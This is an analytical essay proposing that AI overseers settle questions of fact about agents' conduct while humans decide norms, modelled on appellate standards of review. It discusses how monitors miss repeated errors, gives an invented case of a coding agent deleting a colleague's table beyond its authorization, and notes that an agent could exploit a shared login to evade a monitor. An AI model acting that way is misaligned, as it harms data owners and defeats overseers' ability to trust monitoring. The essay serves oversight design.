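# Facts for AI, Norms for Humans: Dividing Oversight Work by the Standards of Appellate Review

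## Standards of review and the proposal to divide AI oversight

A standard of review determines how much weight an appeals court gives to the decision of the court or agency below it. US federal appeals courts mostly accept a trial court's findings of fact but decide questions of law for themselves. The fact-norm split is a proposal to divide AI oversight in the same way. AI systems would settle questions of fact about other AI systems' conduct: what happened, which system did it, and what that system knew or intended. Humans would settle questions of norm, meaning what a rule or standard permits, requires or treats as good enough.

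The proposal responds to the volume of work that AI agents produce. An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as running commands and editing files, and each task leaves a transcript, or trajectory. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories in five months. Even ten million would be roughly 67,000 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take some 700 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, and five minutes is probably too little for a long coding session.

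Companies therefore give much of the reading to other AI systems. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which an AI model reviews the transcripts and flags suspicious activity, and human reviewers judge what it flags. Such a model is an AI overseer, an AI system that examines another AI system's conduct or output and reports what it finds.

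Which oversight work should remain with humans is less settled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that technology may support. On this definition, overseers watch how the system behaves, catch its mistakes and breakdowns, notice when someone has deliberately manipulated it, judge whether its results are just and fair, and step in when they need to. Much of this is fact-finding, which a machine can do over far more material than a person can. The fact-norm split assigns that work to an AI overseer and leaves the normative judgments to humans. This gives the AI more than a supporting role, since a human would ordinarily have to accept its findings.

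### What an appeal is

A federal lawsuit begins in a trial court, called a district court, where witnesses testify, the parties submit documents, and a judge or jury decides what happened. Those decisions are findings of fact. The judge also rules on what the law requires. The losing party can usually appeal to a court of appeals, where a panel of three judges normally hears the case. Courts also review many decisions by government agencies, for example on immigration or disability benefits. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service, the courts of appeals handle more than 50,000 cases a year, while the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100, so the panel's decision is final for nearly everyone who appeals.

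Appellate judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They work from the record, which is the evidence and findings that the first decision-maker passes up to them. A party who forgot to present a document at trial generally cannot present it on appeal. According to the Tenth Circuit's *Record on Appeal*, a page of guidance for people who appeal without a lawyer, the purpose of an appeal is to determine whether the district court made an error on the evidence and arguments before it. The party who appeals must also show that the error affected the decision. If the judges find such an error, they can reverse the decision or send the case back to the trial court for further work.

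How serious a mistake must be for an appeals court to reverse a decision depends on the kind of decision. The Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states, describes the traditional scheme in its guide to standards of review, with separate standards for questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion. The choice of standard can decide the case. In one ruling, the Ninth Circuit's judges acknowledged that a deferential standard constrained them even if they might have decided otherwise on their own. In other cases they have declined to choose a standard because the result would have been the same under any of them.

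### Four tests

The Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) arranges the standards by how much the reviewing court defers to the decision below, from giving it no weight to not reviewing it at all. Four of these standards matter for the fact-norm split.

De novo review, from the Latin for "anew", involves no deference to the trial judge. Appeals courts use it for questions of law, such as what a term in the Fair Credit Reporting Act means. The judges consider the question as if nobody had answered it before, however careful the trial judge's answer was. They still work from the trial court's record, so they don't investigate the facts again.

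Appellate judges review a trial judge's findings of fact, such as the quantity of drugs in an offense, for clear error. They overturn a finding only if the entire evidence leaves them with "the definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed", a formula that the U.S. Supreme Court laid down in 1948. They can overturn a finding even if some evidence supports it, but not merely because they disagree with it. In a 1949 antitrust case, the Supreme Court held that a trial court does not commit clear error by choosing between two conclusions that the evidence would support. The standard applies even when the trial judge worked from documents alone.

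Findings about a state of mind come under the same test. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985), a trial court found that a city had discriminated in hiring a recreation director, and the appeals court rejected that finding as clearly wrong. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because the appeals court had misapplied the standard. It started from an earlier ruling that discriminatory intent is a matter of fact, although nobody can observe intent directly and a judge must infer it from what people said and did.

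Courts apply substantial-evidence review to agencies' factual findings and a similar test to juries' findings. Under substantial-evidence review, a court upholds a finding if the record contains "such relevant evidence as a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" to support it. The U.S. Supreme Court called this threshold "not high" in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019). Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits, and the Social Security Administration had to decide whether he could do less strenuous jobs. An expert testified that the national economy had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. She based her testimony partly on private surveys that she declined to hand over, but the agency's judge relied on it. The Court held that her refusal did not automatically prevent the testimony from counting as substantial evidence, and that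 courts should weigh such refusals case by case.

Congress set a stronger version of the test for immigration cases. Under the provision at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), a court must accept the agency's factual findings unless the evidence would force any reasonable decision-maker to the opposite conclusion. An asylum seeker who lost before the agency therefore needs more than good evidence to overturn those findings.

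Clear-error review depends on what the reviewing judges themselves believe after reading the record, while substantial-evidence review depends on what a reasonable person could believe. Under the substantial-evidence test, judges may therefore be convinced that an agency got a fact wrong and still have to uphold the finding, because a reasonable person could have reached it. Both tests require judges to consider the whole record, including the evidence against the finding.

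Abuse-of-discretion review covers choices that the law leaves to the trial judge, such as whether to exclude testimony. These choices usually have several acceptable answers, so the appeals court defers to the judge's answer unless it is, in the Ninth Circuit's phrase, "beyond the pale of reasonable justification under the circumstances". By definition, a judge also abuses discretion by applying the wrong law or relying on a clearly erroneous finding of fact. The Georgetown Law Writing Center adds that an appeals court will also send a case back if the judge overlooked relevant factors or considered irrelevant ones.

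### The proposed division

The fact-norm split applies this arrangement to AI oversight, with the AI overseer in the role of the trial court or agency and the human in the role of the appeals court. The overseer reads an agent's transcript and the surrounding system logs, decides what happened, and passes the evidence and its findings to a human as the record. This referral is called an escalation. The human accepts the findings of fact unless they fail a deferential test, and decides the question of norm de novo. The overseer may well have an opinion about the norm, as a trial judge has a view of the law, but the human gives it no weight.

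As stated, the proposal does not specify which deferential test the human should use. An overseer that hears both sides of a dispute and rules on it resembles a trial judge, which suggests clear-error review. One that applies specialist knowledge to technical material is more like an expert agency, which suggests the more deferential substantial-evidence test. Under either test, the human would still have to read the record in an escalated case, but would not have to collect the evidence or examine the cases that are never escalated. Abuse-of-discretion review could also apply to an overseer's choices about its own inquiry, such as which logs to pull or whether to pause an agent while someone investigates.

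The mapping from courts to AI oversight is loose at one point. In court, the losing party decides whether to appeal and has a strong reason to point out mistakes. AI monitoring usually has no such party. The overseer itself decides which cases go up, so a case it clears normally gets no review, which is the most deferential end of the continuum. SecurityBrief New Zealand, reporting figures from OpenAI, put the number of conversations with moderate-severity alerts at about 1,000. Many of these came from exercises the company had staged, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. That is at most about one in ten thousand of the tens of millions of trajectories. For nearly all the rest, the monitor's decision was in practice final unless an employee reported something separately.

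Humans already defer to AI systems on many facts by not checking them. The fact-norm split would add a rule for the cases they do check. Today, reviewers who receive a flag can read the transcript and decide for themselves what the agent did. Under the split, they would need a reason that meets a stated standard to depart from the overseer's account, and they could spend their time judging whether the agent's conduct was acceptable.

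### An example: the deleted table

An invented case makes the division concrete. A software team keeps a staging database, a copy of its live system on which it tests changes before release. A member of the team tells a coding agent to "clean up the staging database". The agent deletes a number of tables, including one that a colleague was using. An AI overseer goes through the agent's transcript and the database logs. Five questions arise:

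1. Did the agent run the command that deleted the table?
2. Did it know that the table was in use?
3. Was the deletion within its authorization?
4. Was the harm serious enough to report?
5. Should agents ever delete shared data without asking?

Whether the agent ran the command looks like a question of fact, and a log entry usually settles it. But if two agents share a login and the log records only the login, the overseer might infer from the timing that the cleanup agent was responsible, while a human reading the same record thinks the other agent slightly more likely. Under de novo review, the human's answer would replace the overseer's, but under clear-error review the overseer's finding would stand because the human is not firmly convinced that it is wrong.

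Suppose the human is firmly convinced the other agent did it, but concedes that a sensible person could read the timing as the overseer did. The human would overturn the finding under clear-error review but uphold it under substantial-evidence review. If the overseer never opened the other agent's transcript, the human could also ask whether leaving it out was a defensible use of discretion.

Whether agents should ever delete shared data without asking looks like a question of norm, which the proposal assigns to a human. Statistics on how often such deletions go wrong would help answer it, but they cannot determine how much risk a team should accept in exchange for speed. The answer would also govern every later agent the team uses, much as an appeals court's reading of a statute binds the trial courts below it.

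The three questions in between are the difficult ones. American courts would class knowledge as a fact, as they do intent, so the split would leave it to the overseer. But suppose the transcript shows that the agent listed the active database connections four minutes before the deletion, that the colleague's connection was on the list, and that the agent never mentioned it again. Two reviewers could agree on every line and still disagree about whether the agent knew, because they disagree about what counts as knowing for such a system.

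Authorization raises a similar problem. No one disputes the wording of the instruction or the permissions the team had given the agent. The open question is whether "clean up" covers a table that someone is using. Lawyers call this a mixed question because it involves deciding whether established facts meet a standard. The overseer can also establish that the colleague lost, say, two days of work, but it needs a threshold to report that the loss was not serious. If the team never wrote one down, the overseer has to supply it, and a human who accepts "no serious harm" as a finding of fact also accepts that threshold.

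## The case for giving facts to AI and norms to humans

Some of the questions about the deleted table do not fit neatly on either side of the fact-norm split. The split could still be a good way to organize oversight if most questions do fit and the reasons behind it are sound. The case for it has four premises:

1. Accuracy: AI systems are at least as accurate as people on questions of fact.
2. Authority: choosing a norm requires someone who is entitled to choose and who answers for the choice.
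3. Separability: an overseer can find the facts without settling any norms.
4. Light review: a human who applies a deferential test will still catch the errors of fact that matter.

The AI overseer is given the facts because it can find them accurately, while humans keep the norms because they have the authority to decide them. Facts and norms must also be separable, because an overseer that had to settle a norm to find a fact would be making a decision reserved for humans. The overseer's findings still get light review, since it will sometimes be wrong and the human who accepts them needs some assurance that serious mistakes will be found.

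The premise that facts and norms can be separated depends on how courts tell fact from law and on what happens when a finding contains a judgment, which the following sections discuss. The other three premises raise different problems.

### Is AI accurate enough about facts?

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) draws much the same line between "fact-based decisions and judgment-based decisions". Whether a tumor is cancerous is a question of fact, and Schneier thinks anyone would choose an AI that was demonstrably better than a doctor at answering it. Justice and immigration policy are harder, because the right thing to do depends on what people value.

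Schneier expects fact-based work to develop as chess did. Humans were best until the 1990s, when the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player. For a while, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone, but now the best computer wins. If fact-finding goes the same way, a human who overrules an AI overseer on the facts will eventually be wrong more often than right. That would be a reason to defer to the overseer's findings as well as to delegate the work to it. But unlike a chess game, an investigation into what an agent knew may never end in an undisputed result.

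Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a study that directly compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with human physicians on simulated cases. The system could ask for more information about a patient, order tests and revise its working diagnosis as evidence arrived. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

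These gaps are large, and the task is more like an overseer's work than a written exam would be. An overseer also has to decide which logs to pull and when it has enough evidence to stop.

The comparison has limits even within medicine. The physicians worked individually, and the study did not include the specialist teams to which a hospital would often send such cases. As EconoTimes points out, the simulation did not show whether patients would be treated better or recover more often. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently.

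Simulated cases also leave out two difficulties that an overseer faces. First, an oversight case may have no known correct answer, especially when the question is what an agent knew or intended. Each case in the benchmark came with an expected diagnosis, so the researchers could count the errors. Second, an agent under investigation may have written a misleading account of its own work, or deleted the file that would have contradicted it. The 83% score came from evidence that had not been tampered with, so it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall on evidence the agent helped produce.

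A study with real hospital records narrows part of this gap. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes experiments by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess, some of which used actual emergency department cases. In one, an OpenAI model read a patient's records and correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the patient's condition. Across the experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Real records have omissions and irrelevant detail that a written case may lack, but the researchers could still check the model's answers because these patients had already been through the hospital.

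Together, the medical studies support the accuracy premise for questions that have a checkable answer, even if it is hard to reach. The question of whether the cleanup agent ran the command that deleted the table has such an answer, but no later test will confirm a finding about whether the agent knew that a colleague was using the table.

Courtroom fact-finding also involves work that a diagnostic benchmark leaves out. A judge takes evidence by questioning people, noticing evasive answers and changing the next question in response. The judge then assesses the evidence by comparing what a witness said with what the judge knows about how people behave. One objection to AI fact-finders is that they lack the social skills for both tasks. On this view, a language model processes words without understanding them, cannot reliably interpret facial expressions or silences, and tends to give the typical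 answer even when a case is unusual.

The part of this objection about understanding is hard to turn into a prediction about errors. A diagnostic system weighed incomplete evidence better than physicians did, whatever it lacks, and the accuracy premise is a claim about results. The part about taking evidence is stronger when people are the witnesses. If the colleague mentioned the table to someone in a corridor the day before the deletion, for example, no log would contain that, and somebody would have to ask. But most evidence about an AI agent's conduct is already text, and the agent has no facial expressions to read. The objection therefore applies to the minority of oversight cases in which the facts depend on what people remember.

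Results from ordinary office work are a bigger problem for the premise. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades models on tasks its staff do regularly, using the standards it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the two leading models averaged 65%. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

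The weaknesses Hong found would matter in an investigator. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If the cleanup agent and the overseer run on the same model, the agent's explanation of the deletion will resemble what the overseer would have written, while the colleague's complaint will not. An overseer that prefers its own writing might then give the agent's explanation too much credit. This failure has not been established and should be tested for, since Epoch tested preferences about the quality of work, not about whom to believe. Using an overseer from a different developer would be a sensible precaution.

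A fair test of the premise compares an overseer's findings with the review humans would otherwise do. At the volumes in the OpenAI example, humans would usually skim, seldom investigate carefully, and not look at most transcripts at all. An overseer can be much worse than a good investigator and still improve on that. This is a reason to use its findings, but a weaker reason for a human who has time to look to accept a finding that seems wrong.

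### Who may choose a norm?

Schneier keeps value judgments for humans because they have no single right answer. Keith Douglas, a reader who commented on Schneier's essay, asked what justifies this division. If the reason is that humans are better at such questions, the division will shift as soon as a system does better, as happened in chess. The authority premise rests instead on who has the right to decide. A neighbor may know exactly what price a homeowner would accept and still has no right to sell the house. Similarly, an overseer might predict perfectly how much risk a software team would tolerate without being entitled to accept that risk for the team.

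Legal scholars also dispute whether people have a right to a human decision. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, law professor Courtney Cox (2026) calls the two sides humanists and machinists. Humanists argue that a person subject to an important decision is owed an explanation, and that modern machine learning is too opaque to give one. For them, the explanation must be "aligned", meaning that the reasons offered to justify the decision are the ones that actually produced it. Machinists reply that human minds are opaque too, and that humans are often biased. In their view, humanist principles support a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

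Cox argues that both sides overlook normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do. It can remain even after every question of fact has an answer. For example, a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash might calculate almost exactly how badly each possible victim would be hurt, but its designers might still not know whether it should turn.

Normative uncertainty weakens the humanist argument because it affects good judges as well as bad ones. Suppose a judge thinks a statute is 60% likely to permit an eviction and 40% likely to forbid it. She rules for the tenant because a wrongful eviction would do far more harm than a delay. Her written opinion will probably argue that the statute forbids the eviction, even though she based her decision on the stakes. She acted reasonably, but her explanation is still not aligned in Cox's sense.

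The machinist argument is no stronger, since it assumes that somebody knows which decision is better. Choosing an objective in advance and building it into the machine does not solve the problem. Cox has two complaints about that approach, and both apply to the question of whether agents should delete shared data without asking. Say the team thinks it 60% likely that deleting data that looks unused is acceptable and 40% likely that it wrongs the data's owner. First, if asking has no downside, it is as good as deleting if deletion is acceptable and better if deletion is wrong, so the agent should ask. An objective built only on the more probable view ranks the two equally, so an agent that follows it may delete. Second, because that objective leaves out the less probable view, it treats a 40% chance of a minor discourtesy the same as a 40% chance of destroying a year's work.

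For Cox, the important question becomes how many cases a single choice should cover. There is no time to deliberate during a self-driving car crash, so the car's designers probably have to choose a rule for many cases beforehand. Courts may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. AI oversight needs both kinds of choice. A threshold for flagging deletions applies to thousands of transcripts, while a human who decides an escalated case can respond to what was unusual about it.

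Cox's argument supports the authority premise by showing that a choice can remain open even when all the facts are known. It does not establish that a human must make that choice. Cox sets aside who should decide in the self-driving example, and also sees a role for machines in helping with normative judgments. Engineers are already working on systems that treat human objectives as uncertain and can respond "I don't know" when the objective is unclear.

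Accountability also supports the premise. People who live under a bad norm need someone they can question and overrule, and in serious cases sue, dismiss or vote out. Retraining an AI overseer changes its behavior but gives the people it harmed no one to hold responsible. A company can still be held responsible for norms its AI overseer chose, much as it is for a defective machine. So accountability requires a human or human institution to be responsible for each norm, but it doesn't require a human to work out the answer in every case. A manager who read and adopted an AI-drafted policy would meet this requirement.

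De novo review allows this kind of help. Appellate judges can read a trial judge's reasoning on the law and find it convincing. A human reviewer could likewise accept an argument from the overseer, provided the reviewer finds it convincing and doesn't just assume the overseer is probably right.

### Delegating to an imperfect system

A formal model of delegation further challenges the line between fact and norm. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models a person who must choose whether to delegate decisions to an AI system whose values differ somewhat from her own. The paper compares how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the problems and options available to it.

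Handing over every possible decision is very demanding. Even when the system shares the person's values, she must trust its expectations completely:

E_person(X | E_AI(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, such as the hours of work lost to a deletion, and t is any number. If she learns that the system's expected loss is at least ten hours, her own expected loss must then be at least ten hours too, and the same must hold for every other quantity and threshold. Herrmann and colleagues prove that when values may also differ, delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Once she learns the system's beliefs and values, she must agree with its preferences.

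Handing over a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify, because gains in accuracy can make up for some difference in values. In one of their examples, Alice decides whether to open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gets 0 if she leaves it shut and 2 on average if she always opens it. Bob can look into another box and rule out one of the three values before deciding for her. If he shared her values, his decisions would bring her about 2.33 on average, so she should delegate. But Bob's own payoff is Alice's plus 4 half the time and Alice's minus 3 the other half, which makes him too eager to open the box in some cases and too reluctant in others. Alice then gets only about 1.92 on average, so she does better by deciding for herself.

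An AI overseer that has read the logs is in Bob's position. It has information that the human lacks, but if it tends to excuse or condemn agents, that bias could do more harm than the information does good. Delegating to it would still be worthwhile if the bias were small enough.

Two agents with the same accuracy and values can get different results if one has greater reach, meaning access to more options. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to the same three plus two that contain only gains. If each available box comes up equally often, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9, although they reason identically. An AI overseer can examine the many transcripts that no person would ever open. Even a somewhat biased overseer that examines all of them may serve a company better than a conscientious employee who examines one in ten thousand.

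The model does not distinguish facts from norms. Under the model, it can make sense to give an AI system a decision full of value judgments if the system is accurate and its values are close enough. It can also make sense not to accept the system's decisions on an apparently factual matter if its values distort what it does. This challenges the split, which assigns work by the type of question rather than by how well a given system handles it.

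But the model assumes that Alice already knows what she wants from the box, and Cox argues that people's values often aren't settled. A team that has not decided how much risk to its colleagues' data is acceptable cannot measure how far an overseer departs from its wishes. Someone has to make that decision first, and the authority premise applies to it. After that, the model gives the team a reason to delegate many individual applications of the norm, which is more delegation than the fact-norm split allows.

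### Do the courts' reasons for deference carry over?

The light-review premise borrows from appeals courts, which defer to trial judges on facts. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*. A hiring committee of four men and one woman had chosen a man over Phyllis Anderson. The trial judge found that the committee had seriously asked only Anderson whether her spouse would mind the job's demands. The woman on the committee seemed to contradict this when she testified about a remark to the successful candidate about his new wife. The judge took that remark as a joke. The Supreme Court observed that nobody could tell from the written record whether he was right, but that the witness's tone of voice might have settled it.

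One reason for deference was that trial judges see and hear the witnesses. The Court also relied on their experience, since they find facts often and become good at it. Third, having appellate judges repeat the work would take a great deal of effort and probably add very little accuracy. The Court added that the parties had already put their effort into persuading the trial judge, and that making them persuade three more judges would ask too much.

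An AI overseer has little of the trial judge's advantage in seeing the witnesses, because it normally works from a transcript and system logs that a human reviewer can also read. Even if it questions the agent directly, it can save the whole exchange, with no tone of voice lost in the record. American courts do defer to findings based on documents alone, so deference doesn't require seeing the witnesses. But a human who defers to an AI overseer will have to rely mainly on the other reasons for deference.

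The argument from experience applies only partly to AI overseers. An overseer may process more transcripts in a day than an engineer reads in a career, but that experience is useful only if its mistakes are corrected. Trial judges learn when an appeals court reverses them or when new evidence exposes an error. A deployed model does not ordinarily learn from a case unless its developer retrains it or adds the lesson to its instructions. But a company can test an overseer in ways that no court could test a judge. It can stage thousands of incidents with known answers, vary one detail at a time and count the mistakes. A good record on staged deletions would justify deferring to the overseer about deletions, but it would give little reason to defer about whether an agent concealed its purpose, unless the company had tested that too.

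Economy is the strongest of the three reasons when applied to AI, because no company could afford to have people reinvestigate every transcript. The Court also argued that repeating the work would add little accuracy. That is plausible when one judge reviews another, because both have similar abilities and the second sees less of the evidence. But a human and an AI may fail on quite different cases, so a person's review could catch mistakes that the same model would miss on a second look, although it could also replace correct findings with mistaken ones.

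The Court's point about the parties hardly applies here. Anderson and the city each had a lawyer looking for weaknesses in the other side's evidence before the judge made any findings. The colleague who lost the table may never learn that an overseer examined the incident, and nobody argues that the other agent did it. Courts defer to findings made after the parties have contested the facts, so an organization that wants the same assurance would have to create a contest, perhaps by having a second system argue against each important finding before a human sees it.

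A deferential reviewer can still catch some errors. If the overseer blames the cleanup agent but the log plainly shows another login, the reviewer should easily form a firm conviction that the finding is wrong. Plausible errors are much harder to catch, and people's tendency to rely too heavily on machines adds to the difficulty. Under substantial-evidence review, a human may have to uphold a plausible error even after noticing it.

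### Random errors and repeated errors

Two fact-finders with the same error rate can present different problems for a reviewer. Suppose an organization has 10,000 incidents a year and divides them equally among 100 human judges. Each judge gets the facts wrong in 2% of cases, at random. Together they make about 200 wrong findings a year, scattered over every kind of incident.

Now suppose one AI model decides all 10,000 incidents and is wrong only about the 2% in which two agents share a login. The database log uses universal time while the agents' transcripts use local time, and the model matches the two without converting them, so it names the wrong agent in every one of these incidents. It also produces 200 wrong findings, but they are all of the same type.

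| | 100 judges with random errors | One model with a repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings in 10,000 incidents | about 200 | 200 |
| Wrong findings in the 200 shared-login incidents | about 4 | 200 |
| Incidents in which a second judge, or a second run of the model, also gets the facts wrong | about 4 | 200 |

A second opinion is valuable when errors are random. If two judges each err at random on 2% of incidents, the chance that both get the same incident wrong is 1 in 2,500. Running the model again adds nothing, because the second run makes the same mistake. Its agreement with the first run could give a reviewer false confidence.

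The wrong findings also fall on different people. A team with ten shared-login incidents can expect 0.2 wrong findings from the human judges, but gets ten from the model. A team without shared logins gets none from the model and may reasonably report that it works perfectly.

Inconsistency helps expose random errors. If four out of 200 similar incidents come out differently from the rest, someone may ask why. But the model's 200 findings all agree, and each comes with a tidy timeline that seems to support it. A reviewer who reads only that timeline and applies the clear-error test has no obvious reason to object to any of them. The light-review premise fails here even though the model's overall accuracy is 98%.

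Repeated errors are also easier to exploit. An agent trying to avoid blame could learn to act through a shared login, whereas it could not count on being assigned a careless judge. If shared-login incidents rose from 2% to 20% of the total, the model would make 2,000 wrong findings a year, even if its accuracy on each type of incident stayed the same.

A repeated error is much easier to repair, though, once somebody finds it. Correcting how the AI handles time zones would fix all 200 findings and prevent the same error in the next 200. When a human judge makes 200 careless findings, catching one is almost no help in locating the other 199.

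This suggests using human time to check a small random sample of incidents thoroughly, which would probably reveal the time-zone error. Light review of every escalated case would probably miss it. If reviewers picked 150 of the 10,000 incidents at random and worked out the facts from the original logs, they would have about a 95% chance of including at least one shared-login incident, and would include three on average. At an hour each, these checks would take 150 hours, compared with 10,000 hours for every incident. Anyone proposing that courts review all AI-assisted rulings de novo would also have to justify that kind of workload. The sample must include incidents that the overseer cleared, since those never reach a human through escalation.

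Real fact-finders fall between the two extremes. Human judges share training and prejudices, so some of their errors repeat, and a model's answer may change with the wording of a transcript. Random checks also take more work when the dangerous type of case is rare. If such cases made up 0.1% of incidents, reviewers would need to examine about 2,600 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. For errors that are both rare and serious, an organization would have to choose which findings to check based on what depends on them.

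## Is the line between law and fact real, or a label for who decides?

The separability premise is that facts and norms are different things. Appeals courts' practice of separating questions of law from questions of fact seems to support it, but that distinction doesn't always sort questions the same way as the distinction between what ought to be and what is.

Courts treat some descriptive questions as questions of law, including what the drafters of a statute meant and whether a legislature has repealed it. A historian could investigate either question, and the second depends on whether certain events happened. *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, by law professor Haley Proctor (2024), explains that a judge answers such questions without a jury and may look beyond the parties' evidence. In a 1996 case about a safety law for railroad cars, the Supreme Court pieced together the history of car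 couplers from outside sources and used it to decide what the law meant.

Negligence is an evaluative question, because it depends on how careful someone should have been. Courts still usually leave it to the jury, along with the facts. In *Railroad Co. v. Stout* (1874), a railroad turntable crushed the foot of a six-year-old boy who was playing on it, and nobody disputed how it happened. The company argued that the judge should therefore decide whether it had been negligent. The Supreme Court disagreed, because it thought jurors would draw more sensible conclusions from the admitted facts than a judge would.

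Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of question:

| | Courts treat it as fact | Courts treat it as law |
|---|---|---|
| What is (descriptive) | Did the defendant pull the trigger? | What did the drafters of the statute mean? |
| What ought to be (evaluative) | Did the railroad take enough care? | Should a reporter have to check sources before publishing an accusation? |

The reporter example comes from American libel law, under which public officials must prove that a publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Judges can leave "reckless" as it stands or spell out what it requires of reporters. Monaghan (1985), in *Constitutional Fact Review*, calls this choice a policy decision, and a court that gives a general answer is making law.

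According to Proctor, courts sort questions of law from questions of fact by the role the answer plays in the case. A question is one of law if its answer helps the court formulate the rule it will use, and one of fact if the court applies the rule to the answer. Even a question about the law can count as factual. In one case, an insurance policy excluded losses caused by any employee whom the employer knew to have committed a "fraudulent or dishonest act". The employer had hired someone it knew had been arrested for breaking into a filling station and taking tires. The law's classification of such conduct as burglary and larceny counted as a fact in the case, because the rule the court was applying came from the policy.

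Because of this mismatch, anyone who proposes the fact-norm split must choose between the courts' labels and the line between "is" and "ought". Under the courts' labels, humans would have to work out what a policy's drafter meant, even though an AI might do this well from old drafts and messages. The AI overseer would also decide whether an agent had been careful enough, which is largely a question about norms. Under the is-ought line, humans would decide whether the agent had been careful enough, but courts do not divide their work that way, so their practice would lend the proposal less support.

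### Does policy alone draw the line?

Some scholars doubt that the courts' labels mark any deep difference between questions. In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2017, first published in 2003), Pardo and Allen deny that law and fact are different kinds of thing (an ontological difference), that people come to know them in different ways (an epistemological one), and that analyzing the two concepts will separate them. In their view, courts use the labels to assign the authority to decide, and do so for practical reasons.

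They name three factors that drive it. The first is the relationship between judge and jury, since calling a question "law" takes it away from the jury. The second is convention. People already have some idea of what "law" and "fact" mean, so a judge would struggle to describe who pulled a trigger as a question of law. The third is generality. Matters that affect many cases tend to count as law, and highly specific, local ones as fact.

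Courts' changing use of the labels "law" and "fact" gives a good deal of support to the view that they are labels for who decides. English and American judges once treated the content of foreign law as a question of fact. American federal courts now treat it as a question of law, though they still answer it with procedures that resemble fact-finding. No change in foreign statutes caused this shift. Proctor notes in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026) that courts have also described whether someone is an "employee" as a legal, a factual and a mixed question in different contexts.

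Two old tariff cases show that a question's subject matter may do little to determine whether it is one of law or fact. In 1885 the Supreme Court decided whether the seeds of beets, cabbages, turnips and mangel-wurzels (a root crop for cattle) were "garden seeds", on which importers owed duty. It defined the phrase as seeds of plants grown in small plots beside a house, mainly for people to eat. It then accepted the trial court's findings about how people grew each plant, and held that only the beet and cabbage seeds qualified. The Court warned that its decision set no general rule for cases with different facts.

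Eight years later, the Court had to decide whether a tomato was a fruit or a vegetable. It again relied on knowledge of how people use produce, but this time to interpret the word "vegetables" in the statute. It refused to treat dictionary definitions as evidence and saw no need for testimony about the uses of various plants. Its answer was a rule of law covering every imported tomato. Proctor points out that the facts in the two cases were nearly identical in kind. They moved from one category to the other because the Court chose to make them part of a narrower rule.

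In a 1927 passage that Monaghan quotes, John Dickinson, a scholar of administrative law, wrote that law and fact run into each other without a break, and that "the knife of policy alone effects an artificial cleavage". He suspected that courts called a question "fact" when they did not want to review the answer and "law" when they did.

James Bradley Thayer, who wrote on evidence and jury trials, had made a related point in 1890. Judges interpreted written documents, but Thayer did not think a document's meaning was mainly a question of law. He thought judges had the job for policy reasons, because important and lasting documents needed a fixed meaning and should therefore go to the tribunal that was most permanent, best instructed and most likely to follow precedent.

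Dickinson's claim goes further than Pardo and Allen's. If courts drew the line by policy alone, they could call anything a fact whenever that was convenient. Pardo and Allen's appeal to convention allows for some limit, because a label that departs too far from ordinary usage will persuade nobody.

### Do the clear cases save the distinction?

Monaghan considers the charge that the distinction between law and fact is incoherent "greatly overdrawn". In his account, law and fact are "points of rest and relative stability on a continuum of experience". The distinction is still meaningful despite hard cases in the middle, because other cases are clear. A person who knows nothing about the applicable law can still find out who did what, when and where. A statement of law is general and applies to every case within its terms.

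Two of the questions about the deleted table fit this description well. Anyone who can read a database log can investigate whether the agent ran the command, even without knowing the team's rules. The question of whether agents should ever delete shared data without asking is plainly general. Dickinson's account exaggerates a decision-maker's freedom on questions like these.

Part of Monaghan's argument depends on the US Constitution, which uses the words "law" and "fact", so American courts have to make sense of them. A company writing an oversight policy has no such obligation and could choose other categories.

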